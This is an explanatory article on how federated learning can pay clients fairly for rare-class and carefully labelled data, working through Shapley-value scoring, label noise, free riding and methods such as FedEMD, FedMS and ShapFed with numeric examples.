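# Paying for high-quality and rare-class contributions in federated learning

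## Federated learning, rare classes and the reasons to pay

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data held by many separate owners, without the owners handing the data over. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a coordinating party, the server, which combines the results into a joint model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phone keyboards and photo apps in mind. Google has since used it for next-word prediction on Android, and Apple for Siri's speech recognition. According to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), hospitals have used it to train models on medical records, and banks have used it to train fraud detectors.

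Joining such a federation is voluntary and takes resources, so whoever wants the model may have to pay participants. It is less clear what they should pay for. Many of these models sort examples into classes, such as scans with and without a bleed. Some classes are rare, meaning that few examples have that label and few clients hold any. One hospital's fifty scans of an uncommon disease may be the only reason the joint model can recognise that disease, but if someone labelled them carelessly, they may teach the model errors.

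### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. The server picks some of the clients, often at random, and sends each of them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each client makes a few passes over its own examples, adjusting the parameters to fit them better, and sends its version back. The server then takes a weighted average of the versions, and that average is the model for the next round. McMahan and colleagues named this federated averaging, or FedAvg. Peng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Second Opinion for Every Label*, write it for M clients, all taking part, as

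$$\theta^{r+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k^{r}$$

where $\theta_k^r$ is the model that client k sends back in round r, $n_k$ is the number of examples client k holds, and n is the total across clients.

Every client begins the round from the server's copy of the model because averaging parameters works better when models share a starting point. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognising models with different random starting points, the result performed badly. When both models started from the same point and then trained on different data, the average did better on the full dataset than either model alone.

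The weights $n_k/n$ give a client with few samples little influence, even if it is the only one holding a rare class. Suppose three hospitals hold 6,000, 3,950 and 50 scans, and the third hospital's 50 are the only scans of a rare disease. Their weights are 0.6, 0.395 and 0.005. If the hospitals return values of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.90 for one parameter, the new value is 0.120 + 0.1185 + 0.0045 = 0.243. Without the third hospital it would have been about 0.240, so the only hospital with evidence about the disease moved the parameter by about 0.003. Random selection makes this worse in a large federation. If the server draws a tenth of the clients each round, a client that alone holds a class misses about nine rounds in ten.

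### Who the clients are, and what the server cannot see

*A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Zeng, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of federated learning. In cross-device learning, the clients are devices such as phones and sensors, and there can be from a hundred to ten billion of them. In cross-silo learning, the clients are institutions such as hospitals and financial companies, usually fewer than a hundred.

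A phone owner who takes part uses battery and bandwidth and takes on some risk to privacy. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to volunteer only while charging and on unmetered wi-fi, with uploads of 1 MB per second or less. The owner can also get nothing in return. Németh, Lozano and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* that a device that disconnects after taking part may never receive the improved model. Institutions have bigger machines but more to lose, since their data fall under privacy law and may be worth something to a competitor.

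The two groups differ more in how they get labels. Phone keyboards get them for free, because the next word someone types is the correct answer for a model predicting that word. In a hospital, a trained person has to look at each scan and label it. Paying for careful labels therefore matters mostly for institutions and paid annotators, and much less for keyboards.

The server cannot check any of this directly, because the examples stay with the clients. Even the updates can expose private data. McMahan and colleagues noted that, for one simple kind of text model, an update reveals exactly which words a user entered. Google's older system therefore used secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of many clients' updates but not any individual update. In the newer system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload their training data in encrypted form,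 and only programs listed in a public log can decrypt it, inside protected sections of the server's hardware. The operator receives only the anonymised output.

This secrecy makes it harder to pay clients. A server that sees only the sum of the clients' updates can't tell which client improved the model, so a scheme that scores clients individually must either give up some of the protection or compute the scores under it. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also observe in *Federated learning with noisy labels* that nobody at the centre can correct a hospital's wrong labels.

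### Having rare examples and labelling them well

A payment aimed at rare classes may reward clients for having rare data or for labeling data accurately. A hospital has scans of a rare disease because of where it is and whom it treats, so money can persuade it to join the federation but has little effect on how many such patients it sees. Accurate labeling depends on skill and attention, and payment might change how people do it. A client can have rare data without labeling it accurately, and the reverse is also possible. A scheme that pays for the number of rare labels at best rewards having rare data, and at worst pays for common scans mislabeled as rare.

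Label accuracy matters more for a rare class because it has fewer correct examples to offset the mistakes. Ten wrong labels make up 0.2% of a common class with 5,000 examples, but 20% of a rare class with 50.

Labeling errors can harm a rare class more than a common one even if annotators have the same error rate on both, which may be a fairer comparison than ten errors in each. At a 2% error rate, annotators would mislabel only one of the 50 rare examples. But they can also give the rare label to common examples. If they do this to just 1% of the 5,000 common examples, 50 wrong examples join the 50 right ones, and half of the examples labeled as rare are wrong. The common class loses only 1% of its examples.

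Mistakes in the opposite direction may be more common. In *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators tend to label rare things as common ones, for instance a collapsed lung as pneumonia, which shrinks a class that was already small. They simulated this on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, starting with a largest class ten times the size of the smallest. At a noise ratio of 40%, the largest class was 40 times the size of the smallest, and a model with standard training reached 34.6% accuracy, against 48.3% at a noise ratio of 10%. The simulation shows the effect of such errors, but the evidence that real annotators err mainly in this direction is weaker and rests largely on examples.

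*An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) reports an experiment on whether the harm from label noise depends on class imbalance. With the total number of examples fixed, the performance gap between models trained on clean labels and models trained on noisy ones widened as the two classes became more unequal in size.

Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, add a result that bears directly on what a buyer of labels should want. They corrupted half the labels in an imbalanced CIFAR-100 and tried several ways of cleaning them up:

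| Labels used for training | Wrong labels | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted, no correction | 50% | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| General correction, first setting | 24% | 79.6% | 78.2% |
| General correction, second setting | 25% | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| Correction that favours rare classes | 28% | 80.9% | 80.2% |
| True labels | 0% | 84.8% | 82.9% |

Halving the errors improved performance by a tenth of a percentage point when the rare classes stayed badly labelled. The correction that left more errors overall, but fewer in the rare classes, did best. Li and colleagues attribute the drop in the third row to training methods for imbalanced data, which amplify rare labels, including wrong ones. The differences are small, the best-performing method is their own, and the data was not federated. Still, the result counts against paying a flat price per corrected label.

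### Label skew and label noise

Clients differ in which classes they hold (label skew) and in how they mislabel examples (label noise). A children's hospital and a cancer clinic have heavy label skew even if every diagnosis is right. Peng and colleagues represent skew with the class prior $\pi_k(c)$, the share of client k's examples that truly belong to class c. They represent noise with the transition matrix $T_k(j \mid c)$, the probability that client k writes label j on an example whose true class is c. Noise is symmetric when errors are spread evenly over all the other classes, and asymmetric when they favor some classes, as when an annotator keeps labeling cats "dog".

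Anyone counting a client's labels gets a blend of the two:

$$\text{share of label } j \text{ at client } k = \sum_c \pi_k(c)\,T_k(j \mid c)$$

A client might report the rare disease in 20% of its scans for either of two reasons. If 20% of its patients have the disease and it labels every scan correctly, the reported share is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. If none of its patients have the disease but it mislabels a fifth of its healthy scans, the share is 0 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. The counts are identical, even though the client may be the most valuable member of the federation in the first case and is poisoning the class in the second.

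Using the model's errors instead of the label counts still doesn't distinguish rare data from mislabelled data. The joint model does badly on rare examples, because it has seen few of them, but it also does badly on examples with wrong labels. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *FedPCA* that giving more weight to clients with high error amplifies the mislabelled data, while giving them less weight discards the rare data. Payments based on the same errors will likewise either reward mislabelled data or underpay for rare data.

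### Free riding and the terms of mechanism design

A free rider is a client that takes the reward or the finished model and contributes little or nothing. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, list the common methods. The simplest is to send the server's own model back unchanged. A free rider can disguise the copy better by adding a small perturbation first, or can submit the difference between two successive joint models as new work.

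Free riding doesn't require dishonesty, though, as a simple case of the model in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) shows. Let every client's benefit be $1 - 1/(S+1)$, where S is the total data that all clients contribute, and let each unit of data cost its contributor 0.01. A client on its own does best by using 9 units, which give it a benefit of 0.90 at a cost of 0.09, for a net gain of 0.81. Now suppose another client has already supplied 9 units and the model is free to all. One more unit would raise a newcomer's benefit by slightly less than 0.01, so the newcomer contributes nothing and keeps the full 0.90. Ten such clients would supply 9 units between them, but their combined welfare would be highest at about 31 units.

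The remedy is to make each client's payment depend on what it contributes. Mechanism design is the part of economics that studies such rules. In its terms, a scheme is individually rational if no client is worse off for taking part. It is truthful, or incentive compatible, if honest and careful reporting is each client's best choice when the others do the same, and budget balanced if the payments stay within the money available. Under limited liability, the server can withhold payment from a client but cannot fine it.

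Not all writers use these terms the same way. Zeng and colleagues call a scheme individually rational if no client makes a loss, as do Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) in *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning*. Alkarmi and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which each client must do at least as well as it would by training alone, which is 0.81 in the example above. A federation that leaves a client with 0.50 meets the older standard, but the client still leaves. The stricter standard seems right for hospitals, which can usually train a model by themselves.

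Alkarmi and colleagues also use a stricter form of budget balance, in which payments sum to zero and some clients pay so that others can receive. This is incompatible with limited liability, under which no payment can be negative, because the payments could then sum to zero only if every one of them were zero. A federation whose members won't accept fines therefore needs outside money to reward them.

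### From measurement to response

In all payment schemes, someone measures something about a client's contribution, turns the measurement into a score and the score into money, and then the client responds. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya divide the server's part into layers for evaluating contributions, calculating rewards, distributing them and tracking reputation. Zeng and colleagues write the client's profit as $\pi_i = p_i - c_i$, payment minus cost, and the client does whatever makes that largest. (This $\pi$ is not the class prior.) Most of the theory assumes that people behave this way, though they don't always.

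Payment schemes differ mostly in how they set the amount. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe reverse auctions, where clients bid the price at which they would train and the lowest bids win. This is a poor way to recruit a hospital whose rare scans need expert labeling, unless the server weighs each bid against what the client adds. Contracts suit a server that has no information about its clients' costs or data quality. The server publishes terms and clients choose among them. In a Stackelberg game, the server announces a reward first and clients then decide how much to contribute. Other schemes divide a sum of money by Shapley value, a client's average added value over all the orders in which clients could join. Some use reinforcement learning to adjust rewards during training, or a blockchain to record and pay them.

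None of these mechanisms helps if contributions are measured badly. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya print a sample blockchain contract that credits a fixed reward for every update if nobody has submitted an identical one before. The contract is only an illustration, but a free rider who adds a little noise to the server's model and sends it back would earn the reward every time.

Zeng and colleagues found that many schemes measure a client's contribution simply by the size of its dataset. If the three hospitals shared 10,000 euros this way, the third, which holds 0.5% of the scans, would get 50 euros, or one euro for each scan of a disease that no other client has seen. The hospital would lose money by labelling these scans carefully if an expert's time cost more than one euro per scan.

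## Scoring a client by what it adds, and why rare classes are underpaid

Splitting 10,000 euros by dataset size left 50 euros for the hospital with the only scans of a rare disease. A server can instead pay each client for how much that client improves the model. This requires a value function, v(S), which measures how good the model is when only the clients in group S train it. The value is usually the model's accuracy on a validation set, labelled examples that the server holds. An empty group has value 0.

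### Leave-one-out influence and the Shapley value

The simplest score of this kind is leave-one-out influence, the value the model would lose if client i left the full group N:

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Leave-one-out scoring undervalues clients that can stand in for one another. If two hospitals hold equally good scans of the same rare disease, either can leave and the model will still learn the disease from the other. Both therefore score about zero, even though the model couldn't recognise the disease if both left. *Contributions Estimation in Federated Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem and adds that leave-one-out scores don't sum to a fixed amount, which makes it awkward to divide a budget by them.

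The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, deals with both problems. Imagine the clients joining one at a time. Credit each client with the rise in value at the moment it joins, then average that credit over every possible order of joining. For n clients this gives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before client i. No other rule meets all four of these conditions, which KhademSohi, Hemmati and colleagues (2025) set out for federated learning in *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning*:

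- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N), the value of the full model.
- Symmetry: two clients that add the same to every group get the same score.
- Dummy player: a client that adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- Additivity: if the value function is the sum of two others, each client's score is the sum of its scores under those two.

Any other scheme breaks at least one of these conditions, including approximations of the Shapley value, as *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out. Many writers call the Shapley value fair because it alone meets them all. But the conditions only govern how to divide v(N). Someone still has to decide what v measures, and for a rare class that decision matters more than the division.

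### Three clients, one rare class

Clients A and B hold only a common class, which makes up 95% of the validation set. Client C holds only a rare class, which makes up the other 5%. A model trained by A or B alone gets 90% of common examples right, and one trained by both gets 94%. A model trained by C alone labels everything as rare, so it gets every rare example right and every common one wrong. Adding C to A, B or both brings accuracy on rare examples to 80% and leaves accuracy on common ones unchanged.

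In overall accuracy, A or B alone is worth 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and C alone 0.05. A and B together are worth 0.893, C with either of them 0.895, and all three 0.933. There are six orders in which they can join:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.855 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| A, C, B | 0.855 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| B, A, C | 0.038 | 0.855 | 0.040 |
| B, C, A | 0.038 | 0.855 | 0.040 |
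| C, A, B | 0.845 | 0.038 | 0.050 |
| C, B, A | 0.038 | 0.845 | 0.050 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4448 | 0.4448 | 0.0433 |

C's Shapley value is 4.6% of the total. Out of 10,000 euros, C would get 464 and A and B 4,768 each, even though the model can't recognise the rare class without C and would perform almost as well without A. Under leave-one-out, C scores 0.040 and A and B 0.038 each, so C would get just over a third of the money.

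If the server instead uses the mean of the two class accuracies as its value function, A or B alone is worth 0.45, C alone 0.50, A and B together 0.47, C with either of them 0.85, and all three 0.87. C adds 0.50 when it joins first and 0.40 when it joins second or third, so its Shapley value is (0.50 + 0.40 + 0.40)/3 = 0.4333. C therefore receives about half of the total, or 4,981 euros, for the same data and models.

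Additivity explains the jump. Both value functions are weighted averages of accuracy on the common class and accuracy on the rare one. C never adds anything on the common class. On the rare class it adds 1 when it joins first and 0.8 otherwise, for an average of 0.867. If the rare class has weight w in the value function, then

$$\phi_C = 0.867\,w$$

so the choice of value function sets the price of the rare class. A weight of 0.05 gives 0.0433, and a weight of 0.5 gives 0.4333. If the validation set contains no rare examples, w is zero and C gets nothing, however good its data. Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) note in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* that Shapley scoring often depends on a public test set, and a public test set may well lack the very disease that only one hospital has seen.

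The right weight for a rare class depends on how much harm mistakes do. Overall accuracy counts an error on a rare example the same as any other, while the class mean counts it 19 times as much. A hospital might think 19 is too low for a fatal disease, and the maker of a photo app might think it far too high. When classes are extremely imbalanced, Chen, Li and colleagues recommend the macro F1 score, an unweighted average over classes that also penalises a model for giving the rare label to common examples. *Rewarding the Rare* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives more weight to whichever classes the model currently gets wrong.

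A small validation set makes C's score imprecise, whatever the weight. Only ten of the 200 validation examples are rare, and what C adds to A and B depends on eight of them.

### Estimating the score without retraining

Computing an exact Shapley value requires the value of every possible group of clients, and n clients can form 2<sup>n</sup> groups. Three clients can form 8 groups, eight can form 256, and fifty can form about 1.1 quadrillion. In principle, the server would have to train a separate federated model for each group.

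Sampling reduces the number of groups the server has to evaluate. The server draws some joining orders at random and averages what each client adds in them. Clients that join early tend to add more, so a better version puts each client in every position equally often. KhademSohi and colleagues use another form, Owen sampling, in which each client enters a group with probability q and the server averages the gains over values of q between 0 and 1. The server can also truncate an order, stopping once the group's value is close to that of the full model and counting the remaining clients as adding nothing.

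Truncation is riskier for rare-class clients. In the example, if the server uses overall accuracy and stops when a group is within 0.05 of the full model, C gets no credit in the two orders where it comes last, because A and B together are within 0.04. C's score falls 31%, from 0.0433 to 0.030, while A and B lose less than 3% each. A threshold of 0.05 is crude, but a smaller one lowers the score of a client with a rarer class in the same way.

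Other methods avoid retraining by reusing the updates that clients send during ordinary training. For every group of clients in a round, the server takes the federated average of only that group's updates and tests the result. It then computes each client's Shapley value for the round and adds up these scores over all rounds. With five clients in a round, this takes 32 quick tests. But each round's score measures what the model would have lost if the client had skipped only that round, not how the model would have turned out if the client had never joined. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) also acknowledges that adding up rounds assumes their gains are roughly independent.

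A client's early update also affects later rounds, because they build on the model it changed. *Ripple Shapley* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) estimates this delayed effect by tracing how a change in one round carries through to later ones. Over 100 rounds, it took about twice as long as plain training, while two earlier Shapley-based methods took 100 and 128 times as long.

Chen, Li and colleagues compared scores in federations of eight clients, few enough to compute exact Shapley values. They removed clients from highest score to lowest and measured how fast accuracy fell, reasoning that a good score should identify the clients that contribute most to the model. Exact Shapley values did best, and estimating them by sampling lost some of that advantage. Leave-one-out was only slightly better than a random order when clients differed only in how much data they had, and moderately good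 when they held different mixes of classes. It was also the easiest score to distort. When one client duplicated or corrupted part of its data, its leave-one-out score varied widely and often rose.

### How much the scores move

A client's score can change a lot for reasons unrelated to its data. For *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, Geimer, Fiz and State (2024) ran more than 20,000 simulated trainings. Three or five clients split an image dataset, and the server combined their updates by one of eight rules, such as federated averaging or taking the median. Changing only this rule moved some clients' shares by up to half of the total reward. The widest gaps probably involve Krum, a rule that discards updates far from the rest, because its scores were usually the furthest from the baseline. Shares under federated averaging still differed from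 those under other rules by up to 30% of the reward.

As a remedy, Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State (2026) propose *FEDRANDOM*, in which the server picks one of five rules at random in each round, repeats the entire training many times, and averages the scores. They tested this in 324 scenarios with 30 repetitions each. The standard deviation of a client's share was at least four times smaller than across the eight fixed rules, and in some cases 40 times smaller. In one setting it fell from 0.057 to 0.005. With a budget of 10,000 euros, a standard deviation of 0.057 is 570 euros, more than C's entire payment when scored by overall accuracy.

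Some of this improvement may come from leaving out Krum, which is among the eight fixed rules but not among the five. The method also takes a lot of compute, since each repetition is a full training run. More importantly, averaging removes only random variation, so if every rule underpays a rare-class client, the average will too. The experiments couldn't show this problem because the clients had similar mixes of classes and Geimer and colleagues judged the scores by how close they came to each client's share of the data.

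### When the server can't see individual updates

All these methods need each client's update, which secure aggregation hides from the server. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) concludes that neither leave-one-out nor the Shapley-based methods can work under secure aggregation. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) observes that client C could still compute its own leave-one-out score, because C knows its own update and can subtract it from the total. But the server would then be basing C's payment on a score that C reported itself.

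One way around this is to score groups. In *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2020), the server compares how much the model improved in each round with how much it improved in the round before. If it improved more, this round's clients gain a point and the previous round's clients lose one. If it didn't improve at all, this round's clients lose a point. Over many rounds with different random groups, good clients should end up with higher scores. The method ranked clients less accurately than leave-one-out, especially in larger federations, even in tests where all clients had the same mix of classes. A client that improves results on only 5% of the validation set has much less effect on a group's result, so it should take more rounds to distinguish its score from noise.

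Xhemrishi and colleagues form overlapping groups within a single round so that the server can compare several partial sums. For federations of a few institutions, *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning (Technical Report)* (2022) still uses the Shapley value but computes it on encrypted data, in some versions with a second server. This protects the updates, but the rare class is still weighted by its share of the test examples, which here come from the clients.

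### Rare-class clients during training

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Shapley Value fair?* that scoring clients round by round further disadvantages those with rare classes, which they call Mavericks. Early in training, a client with a single class sends an update unlike anyone else's and gets a low score. Later, updates get smaller and the model has more to gain from improving on individual classes, so the client's score rises towards the average.

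The intuition is plausible, but the proof has problems. It starts from an influence score,

$$\text{Inf}_k = L(\theta) - L(\theta_{-k})$$

where L is the loss, a measure of error, and $\theta_{-k}$ is the round's model without client k's update. Huang and colleagues derive that the loss is higher without the rare-class client than without an ordinary one, and conclude that the rare-class client has the lower score. By this formula it does, but a higher loss without a client means that the client was more useful. When they extend the argument to the Shapley value, they count the high loss of a model trained on one class against the client, which requires the opposite sign. Other steps rest on what is "highly likely" early in training. What survives is the point about joining first, which the three-client example also shows: C alone is worth 0.05, and A alone 0.855.

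Their definition of fairness is also an odd one for this purpose. They call a score fair if a client's share of the total score, $r_k$, is close to its share of the data, $q_k$:

$$U_k = 1 - |q_k - r_k|$$

A perfectly fair score has $U_k = 1$. A client with half the data and a fifth of the total score gets 0.7. By this standard, the 50 euros for the hospital with 0.5% of the scans was perfectly fair. Huang and colleagues find rare-class clients underpaid only because their rare-class clients hold a lot of data, often more than the other clients in the round combined. We therefore can't infer much from this result about a small hospital with a rare disease.

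The simulations are better evidence. They used four image datasets with ten classes each, and the server selected five of 50 clients per round. In most runs, one client held every example of one class and the others shared the remaining nine. The classes were equally common in the tests, so this class was rare only in that few clients had it. In the published version, *Maverick Matters* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2023), the rare-class client's score rose during training. It stayed below the average of the five selected clients until round 160, although accuracy went up when the server selected that client.

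Part of that gap may have a simpler cause, which is that the rare class is only a small part of the test. Suppose ten classes each make up a tenth of the test, four ordinary clients can each teach the model the same nine classes perfectly, and a fifth client can teach it the tenth. The fifth client's Shapley value is then 0.1, against 0.225 for each of the others. That is half the average of 0.2, even without any special disadvantage early in training.

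Huang and colleagues then propose a way of choosing clients, FedEMD, that doesn't use contribution scores. Clients report how many examples of each class they hold, and the server measures how far each client's mix is from others with the earth mover's distance, roughly the share of examples that would have to change class to turn one mix into the other. If all classes count as equally far apart, a one-class client is at distance 0.9 from a balanced ten-class mix, and a client with the other nine classes is at 0.1. In round t, the server selects client i with a probability that increases with

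$$\alpha\, d_i^{\text{global}} - t\,\beta\, d_i^{\text{current}}$$

Here $d_i^{\text{global}}$ is the distance from client i's mix to that of the whole federation, $d_i^{\text{current}}$ is its distance to the accumulated mix of the clients selected so far, and α and β are constants. Early on, the global distance dominates and the server favours unusual clients. As t grows, the other term dominates and the server selects these clients less often. This relies on clients reporting their class counts honestly.

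The table gives the number of rounds each method needed to reach 99% of random selection's accuracy, averaged over three runs. Updates were weighted by data size. FedProx selects clients at random but adds a training penalty when their local models move far from the joint model.

| Dataset | Random | FedProx | Shapley-based selection | FedEMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 72 | 51 | 49 | 40 |
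| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 111 | 92 | 80 | 80 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 143 | 144 | 132 | 107 |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 180 | 179 | 181 | 95 |

FedEMD needed 25% to 47% fewer rounds than random selection. Its lead over Shapley-based selection was less consistent, with a tie on Fashion-MNIST and a large gap only on STL-10. When the server took a plain average that ignored data size, Shapley-based selection was fastest on Fashion-MNIST, with 103 rounds against 131, but slower than random selection on the other three datasets. With only three runs and standard deviations as high as 56 rounds, the Fashion-MNIST result could easily be due to chance. The STL-10 result is much more reliable, since FedEMD's standard deviation there was under five rounds with either kind of averaging.

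Including a rare-class client in every round can hurt accuracy in the long run. Huang and colleagues tried this on Fashion-MNIST, with one client holding all the trouser images. At first the model learned faster than under random selection, and about as fast as when every client had every class. But most of the images in each round were trousers, which eventually skewed the model towards them. FedFast, a rival method that tends to include a rare-class client every time, failed to reach the target within 200 rounds on two of the four datasets.

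FedEMD worked best when it selected the rare-class client about as often overall as random selection would, so its advantage seems to come from when it selects that client. A flat fee for every round attended would therefore keep paying a rare-class client after its updates had begun to do harm, if the client is large enough to dominate a round. A hospital with 50 scans and a weight of 0.005 in the average could attend every round without skewing the model.

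## Scores that give rare classes more weight

In the three-client example, client C received either 464 or 4,981 euros depending on the rare class's weight in the value function, and someone had to choose that weight in advance. *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Yang, Jarin and colleagues, 2024) instead derives the weight from the model's mistakes. The worse the current model does on a class, the more a client earns by improving its performance on that class. The paper's method, FedMS, uses the resulting scores both to select clients and to reward them.

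### Weights from the model's mistakes

After each round, the server measures the model's accuracy on each class separately. The accuracy for class c, $a_c$, is the share of that class's validation examples that the model labels correctly. A rare class with five validation examples therefore counts as much as a common class with 5,000.

The server then tests averages of different groups of updates, as in other round-by-round methods, and computes a Shapley value $\phi_i^c$ for each client i and each class c. It also gives each class a difficulty weight:

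$$\beta_c = \frac{\exp\left((1-a_c)/T\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left((1-a_k)/T\right)}$$

The accuracies in this formula come from whichever group of updates had the highest total accuracy across classes in that round. The weights add up to 1. T, the temperature, is a constant that the server's operator chooses. A client's reward for the round is the weighted sum of its class scores:

$$R_i = \sum_c \beta_c\,\phi_i^c$$

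Suppose there are two classes, and the model gets 90% of common examples right but only 20% of rare ones. The error rates are 0.1 and 0.8, which give these weights:

| Temperature | Weight of common class | Weight of rare class | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.332 | 0.668 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1,097 |

The ratio between two classes' weights is $\exp(\Delta/T)$, where Δ is the difference in the model's accuracy on them and T is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the ratio can't exceed about 2.7, even if the model classifies every example of one class correctly and none of the other. At 0.1, a client that improves the common class earns almost nothing for it. If the server applied these weights to the finished model in the three-client example, C would get 5,359 of the 10,000 euros at a temperature of 1 and 8,400 at 0.1. The temperature sets the size of the bonus, but Yang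 and colleagues don't report the one they used.

*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) argues that semivalue scores, which include the Shapley value, depend on many choices that usually go unexamined, such as how to transform raw performance and how to weigh false positives against false negatives. FedMS can give too little weight to false positives for rare classes. If the model wrongly labels a common example as rare, FedMS counts this only as an error on the common class, where it may be one example among thousands.

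Suppose only one client trains in a round, and its careless labels cause the model to classify far too many cases as rare. Accuracy on the common class drops from 90% to 60%, and accuracy on the rare class rises from 20% to 60%. The two classes are now equally difficult, so each has a weight of 0.5 at any temperature, and the client earns 0.5 × 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.05. If 95% of real cases are common, the server pays the client even though overall accuracy has fallen from 86.5% to 60%. The macro F1 score would at least count the false alarms.

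### Tests on digits and small photographs

Yang and colleagues tested FedMS on MNIST and CIFAR-10. As in Huang and colleagues' simulations, a class was rare only because a single client held all of its examples. In the smaller setting, five clients trained in every round, and one of them held a class that no other client had. The larger setting had 50 clients, two of which each held a class that no other client had, and the server selected five clients per round.

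With five clients, the rare-class client earned considerably less than the others under ordinary Shapley scores, even though its data made the model more accurate. FedMS narrowed or reversed such gaps. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yang and colleagues used difficulty weights to compute the rewards under FedMS but not the rewards under competing methods. Giving more weight to classes the model gets wrong raises the rewards of clients that hold those classes.

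On MNIST with 50 clients, FedMS reached 80.3% to 82.9% accuracy, depending on how the server approximated the Shapley values. None of the six rival methods, including FedEMD, exceeded 75.5%. On CIFAR-10, FedMS reached about 64.6%, and the best rival reached 62.7%.

Since two of the ten classes were rare, a model that never learned them could reach at most about 80% accuracy on MNIST. Random selection reached 73.8%, which is consistent with 92% accuracy on the eight common classes and zero on the rare ones. The accuracy curves support this reading, since including the rare-class clients made little difference under random selection or FedEMD. If accuracy on the common classes stayed the same, the nine points that FedMS added correspond to about 46% accuracy on the two rare classes, which is a large improvement but still less than half.

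The CIFAR-10 result is less certain because FedMS beat the best competing method by only two to three points, and results evidently vary between runs by more than the reported errors. Random selection doesn't use Shapley scores, so its results shouldn't depend on how the server approximates them, but they ranged from 60.9% to 61.8%, with reported errors of only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

It's also unclear how much the scores contributed to the gains. FedMS selects clients with probability proportional to the exponential of a running average of their scores, so a client whose average is 0.3 higher is only 1.35 times as likely to be picked. If random selection would include a client in one round in ten, that advantage would raise it to perhaps one in seven or eight. FedMS also discards updates outside the group with the best total accuracy, which stops other clients' updates from diluting a rare-class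 client's. This may matter more than the selection, but Yang and colleagues didn't test the two separately.

In the journal version, *Rewarding the Rare*, Yang and two co-authors add adversaries and free riders, and report that FedMS still improves the model and identifies valuable clients. A free rider that returns the server's model unchanged contributes almost nothing on any class, so it earns almost nothing however the classes are weighted. A client that pretends to have rare-class data is harder to deal with, and the 2024 preprint left that case to future work.

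### Class scores without a validation set

FedMS needs validation examples of every class. Tastan, Fares and colleagues (2024), in *Redefining Contributions*, propose a method called ShapFed that needs none. The last layer of a classifier has a separate column of parameters for each class, which converts the features the network finds in an image into a score for that class. For each class j, the server compares client i's update to that column, $u_{i,j}$, with the combined update from all clients, $\bar u_j$:

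$$\Gamma_{i,j} = \cos(u_{i,j},\, \bar u_j)$$

The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The server rescales these numbers and averages them over the classes to get a client's overall score. It can use that score instead of dataset size as the client's weight when averaging across clients. Tastan and colleagues also use the score to reward clients in kind, by giving low-scoring clients a model that contains less of what the other clients contributed.

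One of their CIFAR-10 tests had four clients. The first held every example of one class, and all four shared the other nine classes equally. As hoped, the other three clients had the lowest scores for the first client's class. The table shows how accurate each client's final model was:

| Training | Rare-class client | Second client | Third client | Fourth client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 75.2% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
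| Federated averaging | 74.6% | 70.2% | 70.2% | 76.0% |
| ShapFed | 79.8% | 75.4% | 69.0% | 75.0% |

Under federated averaging, the client with the rare class did slightly worse than if it had trained alone. Under ShapFed, it gained 4.6 points, while two of the other clients did about a point worse than under federated averaging.

On skin images from six medical centres, using the scores as weights improved accuracy at every centre, by 3.3 to 7.8 points over federated averaging. But when the server also adjusted the model each centre received, accuracy at the two smallest centres was 40.6% and 53.2%, lower than the 51.5% and 56.2% under federated averaging.

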